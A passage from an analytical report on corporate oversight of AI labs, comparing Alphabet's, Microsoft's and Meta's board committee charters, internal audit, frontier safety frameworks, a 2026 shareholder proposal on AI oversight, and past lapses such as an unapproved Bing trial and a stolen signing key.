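Sarbanes-Oxley testers start from materiality, so the lab's place in that work depends on its size relative to Alphabet's profit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of data from company filings, puts Alphabet's net income for 2025 at $132.2 billion. Income before tax was higher, since Alphabet pays tax on its profits. The 5% rule of thumb therefore gives a threshold of at least

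0.05 × $132.2 billion = $6.6 billion.

The UK company's administrative expenses in 2024 were £1,114 million, or about $1.4 billion, far below the threshold of at least $5 billion that the same calculation gives for that year. Its revenue is excluded from the consolidated accounts because it comes from other group companies. Its expenses are also a poor measure of the work done in London. They fell by £277 million in a year, which the directors attributed to lower charges from other group companies.

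The lab is much larger when measured as an activity. Alphabet's annual reports place the development of its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", which the company does not allocate to business segments such as Google Cloud. These also include corporate overheads, philanthropy and some fines and settlements. Together they lost $16.76 billion in 2025, about two and a half times the threshold. Alphabet does not publish the share of that loss that comes from general model development. Given what training the largest models costs, the share seems likely to be above the roughly 40% at which model development would pass the filter on its own.

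In practice, testers would proceed without that figure. Alphabet spent $61.1 billion on research and development and $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025, so controls over pay, share awards and computer purchases are in scope whether or not anyone lists the lab as a separate unit.

Financial auditors also have reason to visit the lab to check how Alphabet allocates model costs. Investors follow the profit of Google Cloud, which was $13.9 billion in 2025. If Alphabet wrongly recorded $1 billion of Cloud's model costs as central costs, the group's total profit would not change, but Cloud's would look about 8% higher than it should. To test the allocation, an auditor needs to know which teams used which computers, and for what.

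Those records would also give a safety auditor an independent list of the models the lab trained. Alphabet's financial auditors may therefore already have access to much of the information a safety audit would need, though they would have collected it to check costs.

### The charters of 22 October 2025

On 22 October 2025 Alphabet's board adopted a charter for a new Risk and Compliance Committee. The Audit Committee's revised charter is dated the same day. The table compares the main clauses of Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* and *Risk and Compliance Committee*.

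| Subject | Audit Committee | Risk and Compliance Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accounts, external auditor, significant financial matters, "major risk exposures" | Principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and compliance with the law |
| Specific risk remit | Financial matters; operations and infrastructure, particularly reliability, business continuity and capacity (clause 5) | The risks named in its purpose, except those that the board or another committee oversees directly |
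| Internal audit | Reviews the appointment of its head, its significant findings, annual plan, independence and performance (clause 7) | Not mentioned |
| Reports from management | Discusses internal controls with management and the external auditor (clause 6) | Receives reports "as necessary or appropriate" and information it reasonably requests (clause 3) |
| Staff complaints | Anonymous complaints about accounting, accounting controls and auditing (clause 14) | No procedure; reviews the Code of Conduct (clause 4) |
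| Power to investigate | Full access to records, facilities and employees; own advisers (clause 15) | The same (clause 8) |
| Public disclosures | Financial statements, earnings announcements, officers' certifications | Risk disclosures in the annual report and proxy statement |
| Minimum meetings a year | Four | Four |
| Members | Roger Ferguson (chair), Martin Chávez, Robin Washington | The same three, with the same chair |

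Alphabet's Audit Committee has sole responsibility for overseeing internal audit. Its chair must meet the "internal auditing executive" without other managers present at least once a quarter. The rest of clause 7 of the committee's charter is looser than the profession's usual model. The committee "will review" the executive's appointment and provide "oversight" of the audit plan, but the charter does not require it to approve either. The charter also does not specify who sets the executive's pay, who can dismiss them or who they report to. The committee may do more in practice than its charter requires.

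Clause 7 also has the committee review "any significant issues raised in reports to management by the internal audit team". On this wording, the reports themselves go to managers, and the charter does not say who decides which issues are significant enough for the directors. At Danske Bank, information was lost at each step between the auditors' visit to Estonia and the full board, so who summarises the reports deserves more attention than charters usually give it.

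The division of risks is hard to apply to an AI lab. If a data centre fails during a training run, the Audit Committee is responsible, because clause 5 covers infrastructure. If an attacker steals the weights of a Gemini model, responsibility probably falls to the full board, to which the proxy statement assigns data privacy "including cybersecurity". If a team releases a model without a test that the lab's own framework requires, the risk is legal, reputational and operational, and fits best with the Risk and Compliance Committee. One internal audit of the lab could find all three kinds of problem.

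The boundaries are loose enough for internal auditors to look into the lab's work. The Audit Committee's purpose still includes "major risk exposures" in general, and "operations" could describe a release process. A chief audit executive who wanted to examine the lab's safety tests could cite either phrase, and both committees have full access to Alphabet's records and employees. The charters are less clear about what would happen to the findings.

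If internal auditors discovered that the lab had released a new version of a model before testing was finished, they would report it to management. The Audit Committee would hear of it if someone judged it significant, or if the audit executive raised it in the quarterly meeting. But the board has mainly assigned this risk to the Risk and Compliance Committee, which relies on reports from management, and these would probably start with the people who released the model. Its charter calls for it to share information with the other committees, so it could learn of the finding that way, but only if someone passed it on.

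### The same three directors

The strongest objection to this reading is that the two committees have the same members. Ferguson still knows what he learned in the Audit Committee when he chairs the Risk and Compliance Committee. As long as the membership stays the same, the directors probably lose little information through the split, and the risk of a finding sitting with the wrong committee is mostly theoretical.

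However, neither charter requires this overlap, and the board can end it by replacing members at any time. Under the charters, only the Audit Committee's chair has a scheduled private meeting with the head of internal audit. The 2026 proxy statement names two managers in its description of the Risk and Compliance Committee's private sessions, the Chief Legal Officer and the Chief Compliance Officer. Both are well placed to report on new laws and lawsuits, but neither is independent of management in the way that an internal auditor is meant to be.

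Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Audit Committee met thirteen times and acted by written consent eight times, while the Risk and Compliance Committee met once. The Risk and Compliance Committee existed for only about ten weeks of that year. For most of 2025 the Audit Committee also oversaw compliance, so its thirteen meetings do not measure the time it spent on the accounts. Meeting counts for 2026, the new committee's first full year, will allow a fairer comparison.

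The committee's ability to judge evidence about AI also depends on its members' expertise. Ferguson is chief investment officer of the firm Red Cell Partners, Chávez is a partner at the investment firm Sixth Street, and Washington is chief operating and financial officer of the software company Salesforce, though Chávez also has a doctorate in medical information sciences. The directors with the longest scientific careers are John Hennessy, a computer scientist who chairs the board, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering. They make up the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee instead. Alphabet lets any director attend committee meetings, but does not publish whether Hennessy and Arnold attend those on risk.

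### How an antitrust lawsuit produced the new committee

In his proxy statement letter to shareholders, Hennessy presented the Risk and Compliance Committee as a way to give "specialized focus" to regulatory and operational risks, including issues raised by generative AI. The letter does not mention the lawsuit that came before it.

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian organisation that represents institutional investors, gives a fuller account in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a filing in which it urged other shareholders to vote against the board's advice. The filing describes a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs alleged that Alphabet's directors had breached their duties by allowing "systematic anticompetitive behavior" in advertising, search and the Google Play store. American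 and European authorities had already investigated Alphabet or acted against it over competition.

To settle, Alphabet committed to spend $500 million over ten years and to change its compliance structure. The changes included splitting oversight of regulatory risk and compliance, previously held by a single Audit and Compliance Committee, between the Audit Committee and a new standalone committee. SHARE had an interest in the matter because it was campaigning against the board at the time, but its account fits the dates and wording of the charters.

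This origin explains much of the new charter. The duties it sets out, such as monitoring compliance programmes, following legislation and enforcement, and reviewing the adequacy of compliance staff, suit a company whose recent trouble was with competition authorities. Reports from the Chief Legal Officer and Chief Compliance Officer are a reasonable source of information for that purpose. When a company breaches competition law, an outside party such as a rival or a regulator also tends to have a strong reason to complain. If a lab skips a test, however, nobody outside may know about it. The charter gives the committee powers to look for such lapses, but no routine that would lead it to do so.

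The charter also contains a disclaimer that the committee "is not providing any expert or special assurance" about legal compliance. This is a sensible protection for part-time directors, but any assurance then has to come from somebody else, and the charter doesn't identify who would provide it.

According to SHARE, the October changes also removed the Audit and Compliance Committee's duty to oversee civil and human rights, which had been in its charter since 2020. The removal led to the argument at the 2026 annual meeting.

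### Proposal 12

SHARE filed Proposal 12 for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada. According to a SHARE press release (2026), the co-filers included the American fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA. The proposal asked the board to amend the Audit Committee's charter so that the committee would formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, along with AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would have discussed with the full board any significant matters concerning AI strategy, regulation, and the implementation of Alphabet's AI policies.

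The proponents mainly objected that neither charter mentions AI, so shareholders had to infer from general words such as "operational" which committee, if any, was responsible for it. SHARE argued that dividing AI oversight among several committees without mentioning it in any of their charters reduces transparency and dilutes accountability. It cited a 2026 study by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The study found that 63% of the hundred largest listed American companies had given AI oversight to a particular committee, and that almost half of the American investors surveyed wanted this written into a charter or similar document. SHARE also named Microsoft and Meta among the companies that had already done so.

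SHARE supported its argument with a list of legal troubles, including a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations and settlements of lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly harmed minors. These cases show that AI products can cost Alphabet money. They are weaker evidence about the dangers that safety frameworks address, such as help with weapons, which have produced no comparable settlements.

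A better example was Google's 2025 revision of its AI Principles, which dropped a commitment not to pursue certain technologies, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. SHARE asked whether the board had known of the change. An audit committee could have an internal auditor check the company's records to answer that question.

The board opposed the proposal. Alphabet argued that the whole board is responsible for AI risk and regularly discusses AI strategy at full meetings, so every director is accountable. It also argued that AI affects privacy, competition, child safety and human rights, among other areas, and that broad charter language lets committees take up issues as they arise. The Risk and Compliance Committee covers AI-related risks "as needed", and the board pointed to its own "unparalleled technical and scientific depth". It also cited public reporting, including an annual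 Responsible AI Progress Report and technical documents on individual models.

At a company where AI is part of nearly every product, a single committee in charge of AI would end up overseeing most of the business. A charter clause would also be easy to adopt and satisfy, since one presentation a year from managers could count as oversight.

The board's answer, however, does not fit well with its own documents. Under its charter, the Risk and Compliance Committee is not responsible for risks that the board oversees directly. The board also stated that the full board already oversees AI risk. Read together, the two texts would leave the committee with no definite duty over AI, only the option to take up whatever the board refers to it. The phrase "as needed" is consistent with that reading. The drafters may well not have intended this, but the proponents wanted to remove this sort of uncertainty.

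SHARE noted that the opposing statement was Alphabet's first explanation since the restructuring of which parts of the board handle AI. Alphabet had therefore disclosed the arrangement only in response to a proposal to change it. An explanation in a proxy statement is also not binding the following year, whereas a charter stays in force until the board amends it.

For assurance, the choice of committee would have mattered more than the wording about human rights, because internal audit reports to the Audit Committee. If the committee's charter had explicitly covered AI, the chief audit executive would have had a clear reason to include the lab's safety controls in the audit universe, and the committee would have had a clear reason to ask about them if they were missing. The proposal did not ask for any independent check of the lab, however, and the directors might have kept relying on managers.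 The proponents did not make the argument about internal audit, so the board did not have to answer it.

### The vote of 5 June 2026

Proposal 12 received 3.73% of the votes, with about 461 million in favour and 11,863 million against, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which took the totals from the Form 8-K that Alphabet filed with the SEC on 11 June. The proposal had no chance of passing because insiders hold almost all of Alphabet's Class B shares, which have ten votes each and carry 58.9% of the total vote. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7%.

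The analysis estimates how other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share went against the proposal. About 12,370 million votes were for, against or abstaining, so the calculation is

461 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) = 11.5%.

This is an upper limit, because support among the other votes was lower if some Class B shares did not vote or supported the proposal. The founders' control explains why the proposal could not win but not why its result was weak, since at least 88% of the other votes also failed to support it. SHARE had evidence that many investors want AI oversight in a charter, but this vote did not reflect it. Perhaps the large fund managers thought the new committee was enough, or disliked the focus on human rights.

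The order of events suggests that Proposal 12 did not prompt Alphabet to create the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee came out of the 2025 settlement, and the proposal complained about the charters that the board rewrote when it set the committee up. The same analysis suggests instead that the proposal led Alphabet to act before the vote, because the company created the committee and then cited it in its reply.

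Under SEC rules, a company can exclude a proposal that received less than 5% support in its only previous vote. Because of the low result, Alphabet may be able to keep a similar proposal off its next ballots. The argument could then disappear from the proxy statement, one of the few places where the board has had to explain itself.

### Who checks the lab's safety work

In opposing Proposal 12, Alphabet described several layers of control over AI. Risk management begins with the teams that do the work. AI governance staff work with specialists in privacy, security, trust and safety, and human rights. Senior managers bring the results of AI reviews into the company's general risk management. These are the first and second of the three lines. Alphabet did not mention internal audit, although citing an independent check would have helped the board persuade shareholders that its oversight was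 sufficient. The omission is slightly more telling than it would be in a routine filing, but a company may also prefer not to disclose what its auditors examine.

Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, and calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". In the February 2025 version, internal councils made the main decisions. If tests showed a model nearing one of these levels, bodies such as the lab's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the lab was applying the framework.

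At that time DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the lab's chief operating officer co-chaired the other council. Senior people who know the models are a good choice for approving a response plan, and their involvement suggests that the lab takes the decision seriously. However, they are not independent of it, because when the AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is applied, the lab's leaders are checking a process they are responsible for. Internal audit could add a check on the councils by testing their approvals against the release records.

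The proxy statement also reports that Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make models produce prohibited output, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Alphabet described the safety evaluations of Gemini 3 as the most comprehensive for any Google model to that point. The number of exercises measures effort, but an auditor would also want to know how many found a serious fault, what the faults were, and what decisions followed, including whether anyone delayed a release.

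Alphabet wrote that "various internal committees that include members of Google's senior management and our Board" oversee its management of AI risks. It did not name the committees or the directors. Sundar Pichai is both chief executive and a director, so the sentence would be true even if no independent director took part.

People outside the group also test the models. Alphabet says it has partnerships with the independent evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Outside testers can find weaknesses that the lab missed or had reason to play down, and they are more independent of its managers than any council is. But they examine the model that the lab gives them, and they cannot see how the lab used their results unless their agreements allow it.

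Shareholders at the June 2026 meeting did vote on something close to an outside review. Proposal 13, from the Canadian firm Vancity Investment Management, asked the board to commission a third-party assessment of what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI products, and to publish a summary. It received 9.26% of the vote, and an estimated 28.6% without the Class B votes, about two and a half times the support for Proposal 12. The assessment would have covered only misinformation, and its purpose was to advise on improvements rather than judge existing controls. Still, investors outside the founders' circle were noticeably more willing to ask for an external assessment than for an addition to a charter.

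The board replied that existing measures, including the independent evaluators, made such an assessment unnecessary. In doing so, it treated tests of models as a substitute for a review of the company's own controls. The evaluators' work would give directors independent information only if at least one of the two risk committees received the reports directly or had internal audit confirm that the versions it received were complete. Neither committee's charter provides for this, though both allow the committee to hire an evaluator itself, at Alphabet's expense and without asking management.

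## Microsoft and its AI organisation

Microsoft builds its own AI models mainly in Microsoft AI, a division it formed in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team within the division to develop models that could outperform people in fields such as medical diagnosis. The week before, a new agreement with OpenAI, the outside lab whose models run many of Microsoft's products, had freed Microsoft to pursue such models alone. Microsoft AI is part of the parent and has no directors of its own, so any independent oversight from within the group has to come from the parent's board and its auditors.

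An audit universe that listed only Microsoft AI would miss much of Microsoft's AI work. Microsoft Research, another division, released Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for software developers, sells access to models from Microsoft and other companies. Product teams combine several models, including some from OpenAI, in one application. To cover every release, auditors would have to follow the models across all these units.

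### Who reviews releases

The Office of Responsible AI, headed by Natasha Crampton, maintains the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building and using AI. It also runs the Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews systems that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), "champions" in the product groups help teams apply the Standard, and a Responsible AI Council meets every quarter. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales.

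The product teams and their champions belong to the first of the three lines, and the Office of Responsible AI fits the second. The Council is harder to place because it oversees the programme, but its members also run the businesses under review, and Scott's own job includes AI development. It can settle disputes quickly and make engineers take the rules seriously, but it cannot give the board an independent opinion on whether engineers followed the rules.

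Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before release. In an October 2023 statement on its AI safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the review process in 2021 and had used it for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The main text of the 2026 Transparency Report does not mention the board.

### Two committees of the parent's board

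Microsoft's board has four standing committees, made up of independent directors, according to Microsoft's *Board Committees*. The chief audit executive reports to the Audit Committee. According to The Org's *Julia Charter*, an undated profile, she is Julia Denman, Chief Audit and Risk Executive, and her team evaluates business strategies and manages global risk and compliance. Managing risk is second-line work, so if the profile is accurate, someone outside her team would have to audit that work.

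A different committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, oversees responsible AI. Its duties under its charter, as Microsoft quotes it, include helping the board oversee policies, programmes and related risks in environmental sustainability and in the social effects of technology, including privacy, digital safety and responsible AI. The committee also has many other duties. For example, in December 2025 its chair, Penny Pritzker, signed Microsoft's statement on forced labour in its supply chains.

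The sponsors of Proposal 12 wanted Alphabet to mention AI in the charter of its Audit Committee, to which internal audit reports. Microsoft mentions AI in the charter of a different committee. That committee oversees responsible AI, but the chief audit executive does not report to it. If her team found that Microsoft AI had released a model without a required test, the finding would go first to the Audit Committee.

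Microsoft's responsible AI leaders, whose programme an auditor would examine, "regularly engage" with the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, according to the Transparency Report. Microsoft does not describe, in that report or in its safety framework, any step for taking audit findings about AI to the same committee. The full board may hear of such findings, and directors can carry information between committees. Carlos Rodriguez, for instance, served on the Audit Committee while he chaired the Compensation Committee, as Microsoft told shareholders when he decided to leave the board. At Alphabet, the audit and risk committees have the same three members, so information passes between them almost automatically while that remains the case.

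In March 2024, CNBC reported that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had written to the board and asked the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. Jones had found that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures, and he thought managers had not acted on his reports. Microsoft answered that it had robust internal channels for such concerns. The committee was responsible for the subject, but Microsoft's own independent reviewers did not report to it.

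### What the framework promises

Microsoft first published its frontier safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The revised version (2026) tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation of people at scale.

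Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks, such as tests of scientific reasoning and software engineering. It does this during and after pre-training, after the later training stages, before deployment, and then at least every six months. A model that performs at the frontier goes on to a deeper assessment, in which evaluators try to draw out its full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and rate each tracked capability low, medium, high or critical.

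A model rated high or critical needs stronger security and safeguards, and must be rated medium or low in a second evaluation before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk that far. The staff send their evaluation results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. In the recommendation, the staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The officers "or their delegates" decide, and must also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

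Microsoft makes the framework "subject to" the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". This goes further than Alphabet's description of its layers of control over AI, which does not mention internal audit. The provision gives the chief audit executive clear grounds to examine Microsoft AI's tests and approvals. However, it does not report that any audit has taken place, and its wording would allow years to pass without one. Microsoft also does not state how often internal audit will review the framework, which board committee will receive the results or whether auditors will judge the quality of the tests.

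The framework would give auditors a good deal to test. Its evaluators must record their assumptions, methods and results, and state how robust the method was, which would help an auditor without training in machine learning ask sensible questions. Microsoft also wants outside experts involved where the risk warrants it, as judged by internal experts who are independent of the model's developers. The outside experts sometimes test the model themselves and sometimes only review Microsoft's tests, and an auditor should record which they did.

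Other parts are harder to audit. Microsoft has set no thresholds for loss of control or harmful manipulation, because it is still researching how to evaluate them and what level of risk to accept. Auditors can check that this research exists, but they have no standard for judging a release on these risks. Microsoft's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks use terms such as "meaningful uplift". Competent evaluators could disagree on whether a model provides it, so the written reasons for a rating would matter as much as the rating.

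The rule on modified models can be checked with a calculator. Microsoft screens a model that it has substantially fine-tuned, meaning that the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the figure for another company's model, it uses a default:

threshold = 1/3 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An auditor could use computing records to identify which projects crossed that line, then check them against the list of screenings. The text does not make clear whether a team must add up successive rounds. Two rounds of 20% each would together use 40% of the original computing, which is above the limit, though neither round crosses it alone. Internal audit could usefully ask for an answer before a team faces this question under deadline pressure.

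### What Microsoft reports having done

The Transparency Report mostly covers the year to June 2026 and includes far more information on activity than the framework does. The table lists the report's contents alongside the commitments.

| Subject | Commitment | Activity that Microsoft reports | Independent conclusion on whether the control worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced models | Screening at four stages, then at least every six months | More than 100 operations by its AI Red Team in 2025, across all kinds of AI products; work with 18 outside firms and government institutes | None reported; outsiders test models and systems |
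| Release decisions | Executive officers or their delegates approve frontier models | Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases | None reported |
| Internal audit | Framework is subject to it | Not mentioned | None reported |
| Board oversight | Framework is subject to it | Regular contact with one committee | Not applicable |
| Management of AI in certain products | Responsible AI Standard | Certification of nine products under ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificates from outside auditors |

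Microsoft reports that it used a "single, converged audit framework" to certify products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. This is the closest thing to an outside audit of AI governance in the Transparency Report. But the listed products include no MAI model, and certification of a product's management system does not show whether Microsoft AI followed the Frontier Governance Framework.

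Microsoft writes in one place that it "conducted" reviews of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, and in another that staff "submitted" that number of cases to receive guidance. These may well be the same cases, but the difference in wording matters to an auditor because a team can submit a case and launch before the review is finished. Microsoft does not publish how many cases the reviewers refused or delayed, or how many launches never reached them. The last number is the hardest to produce and the most useful, because a count of reviews leaves out the launches that skipped review.

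Teams also have some influence over how strict their review will be. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their project, and the software uses the answers to select the matching requirements. Microsoft says this helps non-specialists, and it has added quality checks, but the answers still come from the person who wants to launch. Internal audit could sample launched products, answer the same questions from the technical records, and count how many would have gone to a stricter review.

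The Transparency Report's account of MAI-Thinking-1 is one example of what is missing. Microsoft AI gave this reasoning model to selected customers first and opened a public preview in August 2026. The report describes the staged release and lists the risks the team concentrated on, including harmful content and cyber misuse. It does not give the model's rating for any of the five tracked capabilities, though the model's own documentation may, and it does not name the officer or delegate who approved the preview. The image models get a much fuller case study, which includes a manual review of more than 2,000 generated pictures, but it is about the models' output and has only one sentence on the release decision.

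### The Bing trial in India

A public example of a skipped approval at Microsoft dates from late 2022, before the company had a Frontier Governance Framework. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India with an unreleased version of GPT-4 without first getting the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

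Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that some small trials had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

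Microsoft ran the trial without the joint approval required before a model reached the public. Nobody has shown that the trial caused serious harm, though some users complained of a rude and erratic chatbot, and the wider launch in February 2023 made similar behaviour widely known. The breach matters mostly as evidence about the approval process, which cannot prevent harm to users if it happens after release.

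An audit of release approvals could have found the gap with ordinary records. Search engines constantly run small live experiments, and the software that runs them has to know when each one starts, which users see it and which system answers their queries. An auditor would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Take the full list of live experiments from that software, and not from the team that prepares safety reviews.
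2. Pick out every experiment that sent queries to a model subject to joint review. The servers that host the model would provide a second list to compare.
3. Note the first date on which a member of the public could have received an answer from the model.
4. Find the Deployment Safety Board's approval and compare the dates.

By Microsoft's later account, step 4 would have produced an approval dated after the trial started. If auditors missed this, it would most likely be because they took "release" to mean a product launch. The Indian trial was an experiment on a limited number of users, and the people running it may honestly have thought the rule did not apply yet.

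The 2026 framework does not remove all of this doubt. It requires an assessment "prior to deployment" but does not define deployment, and it lists phased release to trusted users among the safety measures. It covers Microsoft's own frontier models and those it has substantially fine-tuned, so an OpenAI model that Microsoft placed in Bing without much further training would seem to fall outside the screening, as GPT-4 might have in India. The Responsible AI Standard would still apply to the product, and OpenAI has its own safety framework. Auditors would need to establish who now approves such a trial, and whether Microsoft and OpenAI agree on this.

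Because audits review past events, a yearly audit would have been very unlikely to stop a trial that lasted a few weeks. Microsoft or OpenAI could have prevented it more simply by making the model's servers refuse public traffic until the trial was approved. An audit would still inform directors who would not otherwise hear of the breach. *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, recounts how OpenAI's independent directors learned of the Indian trial. After a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it, an employee stopped one of them in the hallway and asked about it.

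There is no comparable account of what Microsoft's directors knew, but the company's first denial is still informative. A year and a half after the trial, its spokesman gave a newspaper a wrong answer about which model had served the public. Perhaps nobody had consulted the right people before he replied, but a company with a tested record of approvals and exceptions should be able to answer that question in an afternoon.

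### The stolen signing key

Cybersecurity offers better evidence of how Microsoft handles a serious risk outside its financial accounts, because a government panel investigated one of its breaches. In May and June 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. In a review published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private security experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul.

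The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key can produce the digital passes that let users into their accounts. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after one replacement caused a large outage. It did not build an automatic system to replace them, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. The 2016 key should have been out of use by 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Because of a separate flaw, business email accounts accepted passes made with this consumer key.

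The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, using detailed activity logs for which it paid extra. Microsoft published a probable explanation in September 2023 of how the hackers had obtained the key, later found no evidence for it, and corrected the text only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the panel. The panel also criticised Microsoft for letting an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to the corporate network in 2021 without detecting that hackers had compromised it. Group auditors will recognise the problem of head office giving a new unit access before anyone checks what risks it brings.

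An auditor could have found the old key by asking for a list of active keys with their dates and checking it against the replacement rule. Sarbanes-Oxley testers do similar work every week on payment approvals. The panel's review does not describe what Microsoft's internal auditors examined, so it does not show whether they missed the key, never looked, or reported it to managers who did nothing. Bruun & Hjejle could distinguish between these possibilities in the Danske Bank case because it had the audit reports.

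Financial assurance did not help. The external auditor found Microsoft's controls over financial reporting effective as of 30 June 2023, two weeks after the State Department's warning, because the key's theft had not caused any account to be misstated. The auditor reached the same conclusion for June 2025 in *Controls and Procedures*, a section of the company's annual report.

### What changed after the review

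Microsoft had started the Secure Future Initiative, a security programme, in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024 after the panel's criticism. Brad Smith told a congressional committee that June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the review. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, placed deputy security chiefs in its engineering divisions, and told all employees to put security ahead of new features when the two conflict. It also promised to replace its signing keys automatically and store them in specialised hardware.

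In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft describes a Cybersecurity Governance Council that supports the chief information security officer, and a process for escalating significant issues to the board. It also says cybersecurity comes up when the board discusses other matters, including "audit issues". The disclosure is modest, but it gives security a stated place in the board's discussion of audits, and Microsoft's published account of AI governance has no equivalent. The reporting line remains a weakness because the security chief reports to the executive in charge of the cloud and AI business, whose products the security rules constrain. The board therefore still has to get an independent view from someone else.

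Microsoft's own incident reports suggest some progress. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot, its AI assistant, to open files without leaving an entry in the main audit log. Microsoft says a second logging system did capture the activity. It searched more than 90 million records, reported no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log. In 2023, by contrast, it could not establish how one of its signing keys had been stolen, partly because it lacked old logs. People outside the company noticed the problem first in both cases.

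Most of the evidence that the wider programme works comes from Microsoft's own progress reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board cannot do a follow-up review because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

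## Meta, Amazon and SpaceX

Meta's board has made one committee responsible for both internal audit and generative AI, under that committee's charter. Alphabet's charters do not mention AI, and Microsoft's board gives AI and internal audit to different committees. A government order also requires Meta to have an outside assessor examine its privacy controls. Technology companies are rarely required to obtain independent assurance about anything other than their accounts. Amazon's arrangements are closer to Alphabet's. SpaceX bought an AI lab four months before it listed its shares, so it is not immediately clear when even the financial rules begin to apply to the lab.

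### Meta's merged committee

Meta develops its Muse models in Meta Superintelligence Labs, which it set up in mid-2025 under its Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang. The lab is a division of the listed parent, Meta Platforms, and has no board of directors of its own.

Until June 2025, Meta's board divided oversight much as Microsoft's does. Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024) made one committee responsible for overseeing the accounts, the external auditor, internal audit and certain risks. Its *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave a second committee principal responsibility for privacy and product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". An internal audit of the lab's releases would have gone to the first committee, although the second was responsible for the subject.

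The board then disbanded both. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) gives a single committee oversight of internal audit and product compliance, "including in respect of cybersecurity, generative AI, youth health and well being". If internal auditors discovered that the lab had skipped a test, the directors who review significant audit reports would also be responsible for generative AI compliance, so nobody would have to pass the finding on.

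Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) gives the other new committee little checking to do. The committee reviews strategic priorities and new lines of business, and advises the board on balancing growth against risk. The charter mentions neither AI nor internal audit. The technology investor Charles Songhurst chairs the committee, and its other members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the philanthropist John Arnold and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Arnold also joined the Audit & Privacy Committee in May 2026, so the two committees have one member in common.

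Product compliance is a narrower idea than safety. A model that only Meta's employees use is not obviously a product, yet Meta's safety framework treats internal use as about as likely as any other kind of deployment to lead to a loss of control. Under the charter's brief clause on internal audit, the committee reviews the process for appointing the head of the function, reads "any significant reports" the function makes to managers along with their responses, and "periodically" meets the function separately. As at Alphabet, the charter does not require the directors to approve the annual audit plan.

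Merging the committees also put a great deal on one agenda. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the two old committees held nine meetings in 2025 before the change, and the new one held five in the rest of the year. That is a fall from

9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 meetings a month to 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7.

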